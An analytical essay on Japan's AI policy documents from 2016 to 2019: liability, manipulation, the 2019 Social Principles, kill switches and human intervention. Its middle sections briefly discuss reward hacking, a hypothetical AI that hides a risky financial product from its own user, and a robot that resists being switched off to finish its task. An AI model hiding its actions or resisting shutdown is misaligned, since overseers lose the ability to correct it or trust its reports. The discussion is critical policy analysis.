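The legal question is who should pay for an accident. Existing law assumed that a careless person could have foreseen the harm, but developers can't foresee every judgement of a system that has learned from statistics. In a related case, a car mistakes a new snack's packet for a child and brakes hard, and the car behind hits it. The fault might lie with the developer, the supplier of the training data or the driver.

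The answer affects the economics of insurance. Insurers set premiums based on drivers and their experience, which makes little sense if software causes most accidents. Manufacturers would then bear more of the risk.

Under its social heading, the report asked whether the law could force older people to drive only cars with automated safety features, since failing judgement causes many accidents. It also expected friction on the roads, where people in automated cars might be frightened by unpredictable human drivers, and those drivers might lose patience with the slow, careful machines. The report compared this to the conflict between smokers and non-smokers.

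The educational question is what drivers forget and what they need to learn. Like MIC's panel, the report raised the concern that drivers would get out of practice. Drivers also need to know how far to trust the car. The report noted that features sold as "automated driving" only assisted the driver, and that people who trusted them too much had crashed.

Researchers needed to build controls that show the driver how reliable the system is and make handovers smooth. One manufacturer's collision-prevention system could miss a mirror or a plain white wall, and could mistake thick fog or the bar at a toll gate for an obstacle. Drivers had to know these limits and switch the system on and off themselves. The report also considers a scenario in which a hacker turns off driver assistance in every connected car of the same type at once.

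The answers depend on one another more than the table shows. It is hard to blame drivers for failing to take over if nobody taught them how, or if the car gave no warning. Shinya Ouchi, a professor of labour law, complained at the last meeting that the "social" heading was unclear and that material on employment was scattered across several chapters. Harayama agreed that the six headings overlapped, and said the secretariat had put each issue where it mainly belonged.

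A more serious weakness is that a problem could appear in the case studies but not in the matrix. The case studies include the question of whether anyone should use AI to make fully autonomous weapons. They describe a war in which no soldier feels guilty about the killing, so nothing restrains the fighting. The January draft of the matrix has no entry on weapons. Ema had asked at the start how the Advisory Board would deal with technology that has both civilian and military uses, and Harayama conceded at the end that it had not managed to cover this. Matsuo noticed a related gap. He told the meeting that cybersecurity specialists always begin by assuming that somebody means harm, but the Advisory Board had never quite decided whether to assume it.

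### Hidden influence and the freedom to refuse

The Advisory Board's report mostly uses the term "AI technologies" instead of "AI". Arai approved because she thought nobody had yet built an artificial intelligence, only technologies that came out of the attempt. According to the minutes, the draft listed three ways AI technologies differed from earlier ones. They could do things that people had thought required intelligence, they were improving very quickly, and they worked inside other products, where users could not easily detect them.

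The finding on manipulation is based on the third difference. AI may steer people's feelings, beliefs and behaviour, or rank and sort people, without their noticing, and the Advisory Board thought this needed ethical scrutiny. One case study describes a dating service that improves its success rate by secretly arranging for two customers to meet, as if by chance, in memorable circumstances. Another mentions a real experiment in which researchers at a social media company changed the mood of nearly 700,000 users by altering the order of what they saw. A third describes a hypothetical chatbot that recruits for an extremist group. It would be harder to detect than a web page because it might not reveal its purpose until it had talked to someone for a while.

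Matsuo and Kazuo Hashimoto, an engineer at Waseda University, objected that advertising already influenced people in this way, and the secretariat noted the objection. They were right that the aim is old, but unlike a poster, which is the same for everyone, a chatbot can try one approach after another on the same person and keep the one that works.

The Advisory Board also wanted people to be free to use AI or to refuse it. The draft findings describe AI as one technology among others, which society should not force on anyone, and suggest considering whether products should disclose that they contain it. The case studies show that this freedom may mean little in practice. A grandfather in a depopulated area has only used a telephone for talking and can't work out how to book a shared ride on a smartphone. If ordinary taxis become expensive or disappear because everyone else uses the app,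 he can refuse AI but will have no other way to get to the shops. Similarly, a person who won't hand over personal data may be refused a loan.

The draft called for policies to stop such burdens from falling on people who lack money or technical knowledge. It did not settle what should happen when one person's refusal endangers others, as the older driver's might.

### Liability, work and research on control

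On accidents, the draft recommended a clear division of responsibility for each level of automation, with insurance to cover the remaining uncertain risks. It also said that people should weigh the risk of not using AI. Members were still arguing about this at the final meeting. Arai said carmakers knew that a rare accident nobody could explain would happen sooner or later. Insurance could settle who paid for it, but not whether it was right to put such a car on the road. Harayama asked the secretariat to rework the passage.

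The members were somewhat cautious about job forecasts and expected AI to change tasks more than eliminate whole jobs. But they thought unemployment and labour shortages could occur together. Ouchi, who was otherwise enthusiastic about AI, thought companies were too relaxed about this and wanted the government to plan for a fairly pessimistic scenario.

MIC asked developers to pay attention to controllability, while the Advisory Board, which cited MIC's eight principles in a footnote, listed it as a subject for research. The draft called for technology to guarantee that people can control AI, ways to pass control smoothly between person and machine, and methods of explaining how a system reached its result. It separately called for government support for basic research on a variety of approaches to AI, since machine learning might not remain the only important one. Treating control as an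 unsolved technical problem was an advance, because methods of control have to be developed before developers can apply them.

The draft attached no budget or deadline to the idea. Masazumi Wakatabe, an economist, wanted the report to end with some agreed policy proposals, but Harayama said it was difficult to make specific recommendations to ministries at that stage. An official from MEXT described a new research programme on AI and society, which had chosen 11 of 67 proposals, on topics ranging from well-being to the idea of responsibility in ancient Greek philosophy. None of them, as the official described them, was about keeping an AI system under control, though a social science programme may not have been the place for such research.

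### Will AI surpass humans?

The Advisory Board had limited itself to technology that existed or would exist soon, so its report covered AGI and superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any person, in a separate box on pages 8 and 9. The secretariat had explained in January that some people were worried about both and that the report should address their concerns.

The essay argues that a computer program works towards goals people have given it and cannot set its own. A machine would need its own goals to turn against humanity, and improving the existing kind of machine learning would not provide them. The essay therefore concludes that a threat to humanity is quite unlikely over the coming decades. Michiteru Kitazaki, the Cabinet Office fellow who presented the draft, went further and said that superintelligence would not be possible for several decades.

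Kitazaki told the members that the essay drew on expert opinion and that some researchers and institutions abroad took the same position. The report's survey of foreign work cites a Stanford University study from September 2016, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, whose panel found no reason to fear AI as an imminent threat to humankind. It also cites a White House report from that autumn. The survey includes groups more concerned with extreme risks, citing the conference at Asilomar, California, that led to the Future of Life Institute's principles, which cover superintelligence.

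Matsuo had just returned from Asilomar, where participants included Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. He told the Advisory Board that the discussion there had been very similar to its own. The two camps were therefore closer than the essay's division between realistic and worst-case discussion might suggest.

The essay ends by defending both kinds of discussion. People can reason from an accurate picture of the technology, as the Advisory Board tried to do, and they can also prepare for the worst whether or not it is likely, as some other groups did. The essay calls for more thought about how the two should fit together. This is sensible, since a town can plan its schools for the number of children it expects and its flood walls for a storm that may never come, without contradiction. But somebody has to be responsible for preparing for the worst, and the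 Advisory Board left that job to other organisations.

### Goals of its own, and goals it was given

The essay's weak step is its assumption that a machine needs its own goals to be dangerous. Reward hacking, a risk that MIC's guidelines listed under controllability, requires only a goal that someone else has set.

The Cabinet Office's extracts from the Advisory Board's discussions include the case of an AI system that works to make money for one user. It builds a new financial product as risky as the subprime loans behind the 2008 crisis, and hides what it is doing so cleverly that nobody notices, including its "master". The system hides its actions because doing so helps it make the profit its user wanted, not because it has chosen a goal of its own. The member who suggested the case added that terrorists might build such a system on purpose, and that it might be wrong to dismiss this as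 science fiction.

The opposite view, in another comment in the same extracts, is that AI efficiently achieves whatever purpose people give it, so they should above all decide what kind of society they want. On this view, AI should not run out of control once they have set the right purpose. This is a better argument than the essay's because it places the danger in the goal. But choosing a goal is much harder than the comment suggests. The user in the financial case would have needed to say "make me money, but don't hide anything from me, don't endanger the banks, and don't do any of the other things I would object to if I thought of them".

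Matsuo's account of Asilomar shows how hard experts found this. Many researchers there hoped machines could learn human values. Psychologists replied that people often don't act on the values they profess, so a machine could not learn those values by watching how people behave. A military specialist thought the idea was naive, given how badly people act.

The claim that programs cannot set goals is also only partly true. A program may be unable to choose its final goal, but a planning program has to set smaller goals along the way. A delivery robot whose final goal is to bring medicine to a ward must first open a door and reach the lift. If somebody tries to switch it off, staying on could become another smaller goal, even without any wish to survive, because the robot cannot deliver the medicine while it is off. Designers may be able to prevent this, but only if they anticipate it.

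Hashimoto came closest to raising this worry at the last meeting. He was less concerned about a program that takes in data and gives a judgement than about an autonomous system built around one, which makes decisions, learns from the results, shares its experience with other systems and draws on further knowledge over the internet. He thought such a system might learn faster than its designers had imagined, and people might no longer be able to trace what it did. Harayama answered that the report already called for a balance between human and machine decisions. Arai thought that companies could not reasonably be expected to foresee what would happen once their products were connected to everything else, and that this was a matter for separate research.

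The essay was responding to a popular fear of machines that wake up and turn on their makers, and its response was reasonable in 2017. Its forecast cannot be judged yet, since "the coming decades" run into the 2030s and beyond. But the reason it gives does not support the forecast. And if learning to control such systems also takes decades, even a correct forecast would not have been a reason to wait.

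Since then, companies have built systems much like the ones Hashimoto described. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) describes AI agents that plan how to reach a given goal and choose each step without instructions. People still supply the final goal, as the essay predicted, but agents now set many of the smaller goals themselves. Their reward hacking has shown that a system can misbehave even when it has no aim beyond its assigned task.

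## The 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

By early 2018 Japan had MIC's draft guidelines for developers and the Advisory Board's list of open questions, but the government as a whole had not set out what it wanted from AI. That May the Cabinet Office and five ministries set up a council under Osamu Sudoh to write a common set of principles and present them to the G7 and the OECD. The council's principles became the Social Principles of March 2019.

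### A council worried about losing

The vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano, ran Sony's computer science laboratory and led a task force on AI at Keidanren, the business federation. Other members came from Toyota, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data, Yahoo Japan, an insurer and two young AI companies. Most of the rest were professors or worked at research institutes. The members also included a doctor representing the Japan Medical Association and Noriko Kondo, who ran a volunteer group that helps older people use technology.

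At the first meeting, on 8 May, members talked at least as much about competition as about ethics, according to the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). Kitano called AI a match that Japan could not afford to lose, and thought Japan was already about five–nil down. Yutaka Matsuo described Japan as a small country caught between the United States and China. Kitano added that Google and Amazon never mentioned the OECD when he talked to them, and that they made their own rules and worried only about Chinese rivals.

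Koichi Hori, an AI researcher, thought the council should ask what would be good for humanity and had no need to discuss whether Japan won or lost. The legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya took a position in between. He argued that other countries would ignore a proposal that openly favoured Japanese industry, so Japan needed fine words that also worked to its advantage as far as possible. Ohya was unusually frank about why governments write ethical principles, but his account doesn't make the principles wrong, since a rule against abusing market power can be fair and still help Japanese companies.

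M. Maruyama (2023) analyzed the text of the 2018 minutes, using the topics of each session to trace how the principles developed. Members began at the first meeting by asking how Japan could catch up, and by the final meeting in February 2019 they were arguing over individual clauses.

### The Nikkei report and the consultation

The *Nikkei* put the draft principles on its front page on 27 November 2018. According to an English version, S&T Office Tokyo's *Japan to hold companies accountable for AI decisions*, the government would make companies explain their AI software's decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to, and would use the principles "as a basis for crafting legislation".

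According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Sudoh opened the eighth meeting, on 13 December, by thanking the newspaper for its attention and denying what it had reported about legislation. He said companies would instead learn from examples of good practice. Yutaka Hatori, the doctor on the council, asked whether anyone could be penalized for breaking the principles. Sudoh answered that they were non-binding ideals and dealt with the present and the next few years.

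The government published the draft at the end of December and took comments from 15 January to 14 February. It received 115, of which 92 came from ten organisations and 23 from eight individuals. In its summary of the comments, the Cabinet Office left ten of the points, wholly or partly, to the separate AI strategy the government was writing. One was IBM Japan's question of what the state should do about companies whose AI people could not use with confidence.

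Also in February, the government moved the council under the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a group of ministers chaired by the chief cabinet secretary, so that the principles could become the government's common position. The experts met for the last time on 28 February and settled the remaining wording by email. The ministers adopted the Social Principles on 29 March 2019.

At the first meeting, Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan proposed a ban in principle on using AI as a weapon. A council member later told Wright that members had debated a principle against military AI, in the spirit of Article 9 of the constitution, in which Japan renounces war. Most members hesitated to put something so political in an official document, and the council dropped the idea to keep international agreement possible. The United States and China would probably have rejected such a principle, but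 it would have been recognisably Japanese.

### Why the council did not define AI

Before the first meeting, Preferred Networks, one of the AI companies on the council, sent it a list of three meanings that people give to the word "AI":

- **AGI.** An MIC team had written a story about a family of the 2030s with a humanlike household robot. The company thought such stories were easy to discuss and could distract people from real risks.
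- **Information systems in general.** MIC's 2017 definition came close to this, since it would cover even the program that turns phonetic typing into Japanese characters and moves a user's usual choices up the list. If the council meant this, the company wrote, it should drop the word "AI" altogether.
- **Statistical machine learning.** This includes deep learning, the company's own business. Experts who understood the technique should lead any discussion of it.

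The council kept the word "AI" but defined it broadly, as "highly complex information systems in general" in the Cabinet Office's English text. The text gives two reasons. Researchers have no agreed definition, and the definitions from the European Commission's experts and a Stanford panel rely on vague words such as "intelligent". AI is also usually part of a larger system. Kitano had defended the broad definition on practical grounds in December, saying that if the principles covered only "real" AI, people would argue endlessly about whether a particular system counted.

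Preferred Networks probably influenced this choice. At the last meeting, the computer scientist Hiroshi Nakagawa recalled that an early draft had focused on systems that learn from data about their surroundings. Hiroshi Maruyama, who wrote the company's submission (not the M. Maruyama who analysed the minutes), had objected that this left out programs like AlphaGo, which can improve by playing against themselves. But the council did not follow the company's main advice to specify each time what kind of system it meant. The same principles therefore apply to a typing aid, a program that scores loan applications and any future AGI.

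The bankers' association, the electronics industry association JEITA, Fujitsu and others complained that the definition of AI was too broad. A research institute on information law noted that the definition gave an odd meaning to the draft's call to strengthen Japan's scientific resources with AI, since it meant strengthening them with highly complex information systems. Kitano thought the problem would solve itself because nearly all advanced systems would soon include AI. The council kept the broad scope and explained why in the final text.

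This breadth works well enough in a voluntary document, since a company can't avoid the principles by calling its product something else, but it would work badly in a law because "highly complex" is no clearer than "intelligent".

### Three values and an "AI-Ready Society"

The Social Principles start from three values:

- **Dignity:** people use AI as a tool to do more creative and rewarding things, without depending on it too much or letting others use it to control them.
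- **Diversity and inclusion:** people with different backgrounds and ideas can pursue their own well-being.
- **Sustainability:** AI helps to reduce social disparities and deal with environmental problems such as climate change.

The December draft warned against depending on AI at all. Nakagawa said people could not avoid some dependence and asked to add the word "excessively". Kitano wanted the passage on dignity to begin with AI's benefits, but the final version still opens with the warning.

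To put these values into practice, the council called for an "AI-Ready Society", a phrase that Keidanren's task force was already using. Kitano's argument was that organisations gain little from new technology unless they reorganise around it. For example, a hospital may buy a program that reads scans, but the program won't help much if the patients' records are on paper and nobody has decided who checks the results. The council applied this idea to the whole country and named five areas that had to change:

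- **Human potential:** people learn what AI does well and badly, including how bias gets into data through statistical error, social conditions or malice.
- **Social systems:** services such as health care, finance and transport adapt to AI and share data.
- **Industrial structures:** companies compete fairly, allow flexible working and invest in start-ups.
- **Innovation systems:** researchers, companies and the public work together, using data in a form that AI can analyse.
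- **Governance:** all of these groups keep revising the goals and rules, and listen to people who struggle to make themselves heard.

The December draft also included a promise to free people from simple and heavy labour. Kitano pointed out that some people make a living from such work and are good at it. The final passage on human potential mentions only helping many people to do creative and productive work, although the passage on social systems still includes the phrase "liberation from simple labor tasks".

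### The seven principles

| Principle | Main demand | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | Respect basic rights and use AI to extend people's abilities | Everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI |
| Education and literacy | Give everyone an equal chance to learn about AI | Policymakers and managers, with schools, companies and citizens |
| Privacy protection | Keep the use of personal data from harming freedom, dignity or equality | Everyone who handles the data, including the government |
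| Security | Balance benefits against risks and work to reduce the risks | "Society" |
| Fair competition | Prevent countries and companies from abusing a dominant position | Nobody named |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | Prevent unjust discrimination and give suitable explanations | Nobody named |
| Innovation | Open up research and remove obstacles to AI | Universities and companies; the government for regulation |

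The Social Principles are mainly for lawmakers and officials, so presumably they should act where the text names nobody. But when a duty falls on "society," any one ministry can easily leave it to another.

### Human-centricity and the missing stop button

Several members disliked the term "human-centric". Ataka found it pointless, because "artificial" already means made by people. When Haruo Takeda of Hitachi presented the principles at a UNESCO forum in Morocco in December 2018, he said he preferred "human-oriented", citing the criticism that putting humans at the centre had damaged the environment around them. Sudoh kept the original term because Europeans and Americans already used it.

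The principle's firmest rule is that AI must not infringe fundamental human rights. The December draft referred to rights under the Constitution of Japan. Kitano thought this was too narrow because Japan was very unlikely to amend its constitution even if ideas about rights developed. Ohya pointed out that international agreements list privacy but the constitution doesn't. Another lawyer, Shinnosuke Fukuoka, wanted to mention human rights alone, because a repressive country could write a constitution that restricted them. The council settled on rights guaranteed by "the Constitution and international standards".

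Much of the last meeting's discussion of this principle was about human intervention. JEITA had asked the council to leave room for people to step in where automation went too far, and officials drafted a clause about designing systems to allow this. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the official Takao Nitta compared this with the European Union's draft guidelines, which included safeguards such as a stop button for malfunctioning AI systems.

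Kitano at first suggested adding intervention as a separate item, but other members objected. Hori said AI often did better than people in research on avoiding aircraft collisions. Nakagawa thought Europeans still saw AI as a tool that people could fully control, while the Japanese idea was to work with it. Kitano then concluded that once a system had proved better than people, keeping a person involved could lower its quality and lead to deaths, and the council struck out the clause.

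Kitano makes a good argument against requiring a person to approve every decision, since a pilot who overrules a reliable collision-avoidance system may well cause a crash. But the argument doesn't apply to a stop button that people would use only when the system had gone wrong, which was the case Nitta had raised. The final text requires people to "judge and decide for themselves how to use" AI. An airline could meet this requirement by choosing to install the system, even if the pilot could not switch it off. Controllability, one of MIC's nine principles for developers, is not among the seven Social Principles.

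### Security and the danger of relying on one system

The December draft warned that AI could not always deal properly with rare events or deliberate attacks. BSA, an international software industry group, asked for less absolute wording that would stay true as technology improved. Officials proposed saying that AI sometimes could not respond properly. Tomoyuki Higuchi, who headed a statistics institute, objected that the original warning was important because people who trusted AI blindly would use it for things it could not do. As a compromise, the final version keeps the warning but limits it to "currently available technologies". The warning also strengthens the case for a stop button, because a system's good average record is least reassuring in rare events.

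The security principle also forbids society from depending on only one or a few types of AI. When commenters asked why, officials answered that variety would make society more resilient to attacks and accidents. If every hospital used the same program to read X-rays, for example, one hidden fault could cause the same mistake everywhere. MIC's 2016 panel had missed this problem, which has grown as more companies build products on a handful of general-purpose models.

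One member of the public proposed adding two principles, one to protect variety among AI systems and one to rule out feedback loops, in which networked systems amplify one another's behaviour. Officials replied that the security principle covered both ideas, but it hardly covers feedback loops. Trading programs from different companies can trigger one another's sales until prices collapse, and variety alone won't prevent that. Nakagawa had mentioned such "flash crashes" at the first meeting and said nobody understood them well.

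### Fair competition

The fair competition principle is the one that most closely matches the worries members had expressed in May. Ryota Kanai, who ran the AI company Araya, thought ordinary people's greatest fear was that a powerful organisation would use AI to gain even more power and win everything. Yutaka Kidawara, from a national research institute, complained that American companies were taking data out of Japan. Ataka worried that the latest techniques were available only in Chinese, and suggested a ban on sharing technical knowledge without also making it available in English.

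None of this appears in the final text, which names no country. It states that if one country holds most of the resources for AI, that country must not use its position to collect data unfairly or infringe other countries' sovereignty. Similarly, a dominant company must not collect data or compete unfairly. The use of AI should also not shift wealth and influence unfairly towards particular groups. A council member told Wright that the council had tried to keep the principles acceptable to both the United States and China, and it is hard to imagine either government openly defending unfair data collection.

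The wording became a little weaker after the consultation. JEITA pointed out that the draft could be read as a ban on concentration itself, so the council clarified that the rule applies "even if" resources become concentrated. This is consistent with competition law, which usually punishes abuse rather than size. But it does little to address Kanai's worry, because a company with the best data and the most computers may dominate the market without abusing its position. The sentence about wealth and influence might apply in that case, but the council gave no test for when an advantage is unfair.

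Officials noted that the European Union's draft had no principle on competition or innovation, and hoped to present these as Japan's own contributions.

### Fairness and what companies must explain

Under the sixth principle, AI must not lead to unjust discrimination on grounds such as race, gender, nationality, age, political beliefs or religion. Yasuo Kuniyoshi, who studies robots and AI at the University of Tokyo, had told the council in May that a program trained on biased data will naturally reproduce the bias. He said that to prevent this, developers would have to teach the program something that was not in the data, and they had no technique for doing so.

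The council placed the duty of fairness "under AI's design concept". The institute on information law feared the phrase would make developers responsible for every use of their systems, even those they could not have foreseen. Officials replied that they had chosen it to protect developers from too much responsibility. The two sides read the phrase in opposite ways, so it was a poor guide to who should answer for discrimination.

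BSA also objected to the duty to explain. It wanted to require companies only to assess what level of explanation would be suitable. The council kept the duty, but made the explanation depend on the AI's purpose as well as the circumstances. Suitable explanations cover when a company is using AI, how it obtains and uses the data, and what it has done to make sure the results are sound.

An applicant refused a bank loan could therefore learn that a program had scored the application, where its data came from and how the bank tests it. The list does not include the reason for the refusal, which the applicant would probably most want to know and which the *Nikkei* had expected companies to give. The list only gives examples, so a bank could disclose more. The principle also calls for open dialogue where necessary so that people can understand and judge what an AI system proposes.

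### Education, privacy, innovation and companies' own rules

The council wanted people to learn about AI from early childhood to old age, and students to study both science and the humanities. It also wanted developers to study ethics and social science as well as their own field. The institute on information law compared AI to traffic, where pedestrians as well as drivers have to know the rules, and officials agreed that education should also reach people who don't use AI.

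Privacy needs special care because AI can infer a person's politics, finances and tastes from ordinary behaviour. People should have a real part in managing their own data. At BSA's request, the council added that not all AI makes the use of personal data riskier, and that technical and other safeguards should be in place where AI could harm individuals.

BSA had less success with government data. Officials drafted a promise to open this data up for AI, but Kitano and Nakagawa thought it went too far because it set no limit on which data the government would release. The final innovation principle leaves the promise out. Under the principle, the government should reform regulations that hold AI back, and data should be usable across borders as long as privacy and security are protected.

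The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI has only two short paragraphs specifically about companies. It says that developers and business operators should write AI principles based on the Social Principles and follow them. The December draft gave six examples of what such principles might contain, but the final text has none. Kitano thought that the Social Principles already covered most of this content and that developers should work out the details themselves.

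### A society adapted to AI

A footnote in the Social Principles supports Wright's complaint that the government expects people to adapt to technology. It describes an AI-Ready Society as "a society adapted to the use of AI", which adopts AI as soon as the need arises and turns all information into data that AI can analyse. People also have to do most of the practical work in the five areas, since workers have to retrain, schools have to teach differently and companies have to reorganise.

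Wright goes too far, however, in claiming that the document explicitly puts technological innovation above the development of society. The council wrote that people must decide what they use AI for, and its idea of dignity rules out excessive dependence on AI and the use of AI to control behaviour for the sake of efficiency. Some adaptation to AI is also reasonable. People adapted to cars by learning to drive, but they also built pavements and traffic lights, and the passage on governance allows for similar protections.

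The limits are much vaguer than the tasks. A ministry can count the schools that teach data science, but it has no way to tell when a society has become "overly dependent" on AI. In December Hiroshi Maruyama had suggested that the principles address failures in the information systems people rely on. This could have led to a practical test, such as whether a town could keep its clinic and buses running for a day without AI.

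The safeguards against manipulation are weaker still, because the council called them only "desirable" and did not explain which kinds of influence count as manipulation. The preventive health advice that Cabinet Office staff hoped for in 2020 respects people's dignity only if they can easily ignore it. The Advisory Board had wanted people to be free to refuse AI, but the Social Principles don't include that freedom.

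## The 2019 guidelines for AI service providers and users

The R&D Guidelines were for AI developers, but a system that learns can keep changing after its developer hands it over. A shop's recommendation program, for example, learns from that shop's customers, and the developer may never see the data it takes in or how the staff use its suggestions. The Conference therefore wrote a second text for the people who put AI to use. It first set out ten principles in the *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018), then published the Utilization Guidelines on 9 August 2019, which added explanations and practical measures.

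Many current AI models don't learn during use and change only when their makers release a new version. There is still a good case for separate guidelines for service providers and users, because one business may use a model to suggest recipes and another may use the same model to screen job applicants.

According to MIC's full Japanese text, the Conference expected each company to decide which principles were relevant to its own use of AI and how far to follow them. This is practical because not every principle matters for every use. A factory that uses AI to check bolts for cracks, for example, has little need for a policy on human dignity. But nobody reviews these decisions, so a company could also leave out a principle because it is expensive to follow.

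The Conference also kept the wording that IBM had opposed in 2017, under which the guidelines "may include" AGI.

### Who counts as a user

The guidelines distinguish six parties:

- **Developers** do research and development on AI systems.
- **AI service providers** offer AI services to others as a business, or related services such as updates and further training.
- **Business users** use AI in their work without offering it to others as a service. They include professionals such as doctors, and government offices.
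- **Consumer users** use AI for anything other than business.
- **Data providers** supply data that other people's AI systems learn from.
- **Third parties** are people whose rights or interests are affected by someone else's AI.

The guidelines define "users" to include service providers, business users and consumer users. A company can have several roles. If it builds an AI system and uses it in its own business, it should follow both the guidelines for developers and those for users.

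The Conference expected more of users who run an AI system themselves than of those who rely on a provider. For example, a dentist who uses an online service to read X-rays can't retrain the system, so the dentist need only ask the provider promptly for a remedy when something goes wrong. A hobbyist who trains and runs an AI system at home may have to take as much care as a developer.

The 2018 draft had another category, "indirect users", for people such as bank customers whose loan applications go through a scoring program. The final text dropped it, so these customers are now in the same group as pedestrians whom a self-driving car might hit.

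### A self-driving taxi

The Conference's draft illustrated the roles with a self-driving taxi. The car manufacturer is a developer, and also a service provider because it keeps updating the software. The taxi company is a service provider, the passenger is an end user and a pedestrian is a third party.

The Conference's English overview of the 2019 text has a model case on self-driving that sets out what has to happen at each stage. For the taxi, the work would probably divide up like this:

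1. While building the system, the manufacturer makes sure that the whole car stays safe even if the AI makes a mistake, and takes reasonable precautions against hackers.
2. Before the taxi goes into service, the manufacturer and the taxi company explain when control passes from the AI to a person, and what to do after an accident or an attack.
3. Once it is on the road, the manufacturer supplies updates, and both companies help to explain any accident. The cars also have to coordinate with one another without letting one car's fault spread to the rest.

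The second step matters most for human control. If a person is supposed to take over under certain conditions, somebody must settle in advance who is responsible before, during and after the handover. The service provider should explain the conditions and the procedure to end users and give them any training they need. This makes sense for the owner of a self-driving car, but in a self-driving taxi the end user is the passenger, and a company cannot train every passenger.

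The taxi company would need its own staff to take over, either in the car or in a control room. Suppose fog blocks the sensors and the car calls a remote operator. The company is responsible for the software before the call, and the operator may reasonably be held responsible for the driving afterwards. It is harder to say who is responsible for the few seconds in between, while the operator is still working out what is on the road. The guidelines require this to be decided but don't suggest an answer.

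MIC's detailed commentary also describes a kill switch for a self-driving car. The AI normally reads the camera images and tells the car to drive or stop. If a person sees danger, the switch sends a command through a separate system, which stops the car safely. A diagram of a care robot also shows safety systems outside the AI that can stop the robot.

The Conference recommended a kill switch only "where possible", as one of the first steps after an AI system has hurt someone or been hacked. It was willing to include in technical guidance a measure that the council on the Social Principles, which Sudoh also chaired, had kept out of a statement of national principle six months earlier.

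### The ten principles and the phases of use

The Conference grouped the principles by their main purpose. Roughly, the first three are meant to increase benefits, the next five to reduce risks and the last two to build trust.

| Main aim | Principle | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Proper utilization | Users make efforts to use AI in a proper scope and manner, with a proper division of roles between people and AI |
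| Benefit | Data quality | Users and data providers pay attention to the quality of the data AI learns from |
| Benefit | Collaboration | Providers, business users and data providers pay attention to how systems work together; all users consider the risks of networking |
| Risk | Safety | Users take care that AI does not harm life, body or property through machinery it controls |
| Risk | Security | Users and data providers pay attention to security |
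| Risk | Privacy | Users and data providers take care not to infringe their own or others' privacy |
| Risk | Human dignity and individual autonomy | Users respect both |
| Risk | Fairness | Providers, business users and data providers watch for bias and take care to avoid unfair discrimination |
| Trust | Transparency | Providers and business users pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain judgements |
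| Trust | Accountability | Users make efforts to be accountable to stakeholders |

The duties are as mild as those in the R&D Guidelines. Controllability is no longer a separate principle, although parts of it appear under proper utilization, collaboration and safety.

A chart in the overview links the practical points under each principle to seven phases. Four are for companies that run AI systems: building the AI, fitting it into a larger system, making it available and operating it. The other three are for consumers: before use, during use and when collecting data. The chart links accountability and bias in data to all seven phases but explainability to only one, though a bank, for example, has to consider explainability both when it chooses a model and when a rejected customer asks for a reason.

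The chart starts with building, so it leaves out the planning phase, in which a company decides what it wants AI for. The effect is clearest in the overview's other model case, a system that watches video of people and judges whether they might commit a crime. The Conference did not address whether anyone should build such a system. It advised the makers not to collect data only from people in particular regions, not to label people as likely criminals because they look frightening, and to consider the rights of those affected when deciding whether a person should check the result.

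### When a person should decide

The Conference wanted a person to decide whether and how to use an AI system's judgement where this was necessary and possible. The 2018 draft offered four criteria:

1. The rights and interests of the people affected, and what those people want.
2. How reliable the AI's judgement is compared with a person's.
3. How much time there is for a person to decide.
4. How much ability one can expect of the user who would decide.

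These criteria work well for the aircraft example from the council on the Social Principles, where the software should act because there are only seconds to respond and it often does better than the pilots. A cancer patient usually has days to choose a treatment, and the patient's wishes matter a great deal, so people should make that decision.

The criteria are less helpful when they conflict. For example, a program might read emergency scans better than the doctor on the night shift. The danger to the patient's life might seem to be a reason for a doctor to decide, while the program's record is a reason to trust it. The Conference did not rank the criteria or say how to weigh them.

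In 2019 it added a fifth, which is how much protection the matter needs. Its example contrasts people handling individual applications with AI handling large numbers of them. This is hard to apply, because a benefit claim is no less important to a family when ten thousand others apply on the same day.

The commentary on fairness adds three reasons to involve a person in a decision: the future is hard to predict from statistics, the decision needs a justification that people can accept, and the data may lead to discrimination by race, belief or gender. The first two apply to staff appraisals, because an employee's abilities change, much of what the employee does leaves no record, and the company should be able to explain its assessment.

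Putting a person in charge doesn't help if the person always agrees with the machine. The ministry's commentary acknowledges this danger and recommends deciding beforehand which points the person has to judge, with the help of an explanation from the AI. It also suggests having a second AI system check the result, or making small changes to the input to see how the result changes. A loan officer could change only the applicant's address, for instance, and investigate if the score dropped sharply. This is one of the most useful ideas in the guidelines, since it gives the officer a way to test the score instead of just accepting it.

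A footnote cites the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made only by machines. The Conference did not propose such a right and left the choice to companies.

The guidelines' advice on disclosure gives companies a reason to involve a person in name only. It says a company should publish a policy on its use of AI if the AI's judgements directly affect consumers or third parties, and should actively notify them if the effect could be serious. The company doesn't necessarily have to publish a policy if the AI only prepares a draft and a person makes the final decision. The Conference added that the person must really be deciding, but customers who don't know that AI is involved can't check this.

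### Loss of control in a network

Under the principle of collaboration, the Conference warned that an AI system could become uncontrollable when it connects to others over the internet. It gave the example of a household where one appliance receives a software update. If the other appliances and the robot butler that manages them have not adapted to the update, their decisions may clash.

The 2018 draft addressed this warning to users in general. The final text assigns most of the work to service providers and business users, who should analyse the risks, share their findings with the companies they connect to, plan a response and inform consumers.

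The final text also adds to the draft's list the risk that many AI systems might make the same judgement or act in the same way, causing competition and control in a market to stop working. For example, pricing programs at rival petrol stations might all learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the owners.

The advice works best when a company knows which systems it is connecting to. A company that lets an AI agent use the whole web can't analyse every connection in advance, so it has to limit what the agent may do.

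### What changed between 2018 and 2019

Much of the draft consisted of questions, such as when companies should keep records of what an AI system did. MIC officials promised to work these points out further in their proposed replies to public comments on the 2018 report. The 2019 commentary does so with examples, such as setting a minimum standard of accuracy and retraining a system that falls below it. It also recommends that companies keeping records consider how often to make them, how long to store them and how to protect them.

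The Conference also changed some of the duties:

- Fairness now covers groups as well as individuals. An earlier overview of the 2019 report still mentioned only individuals.
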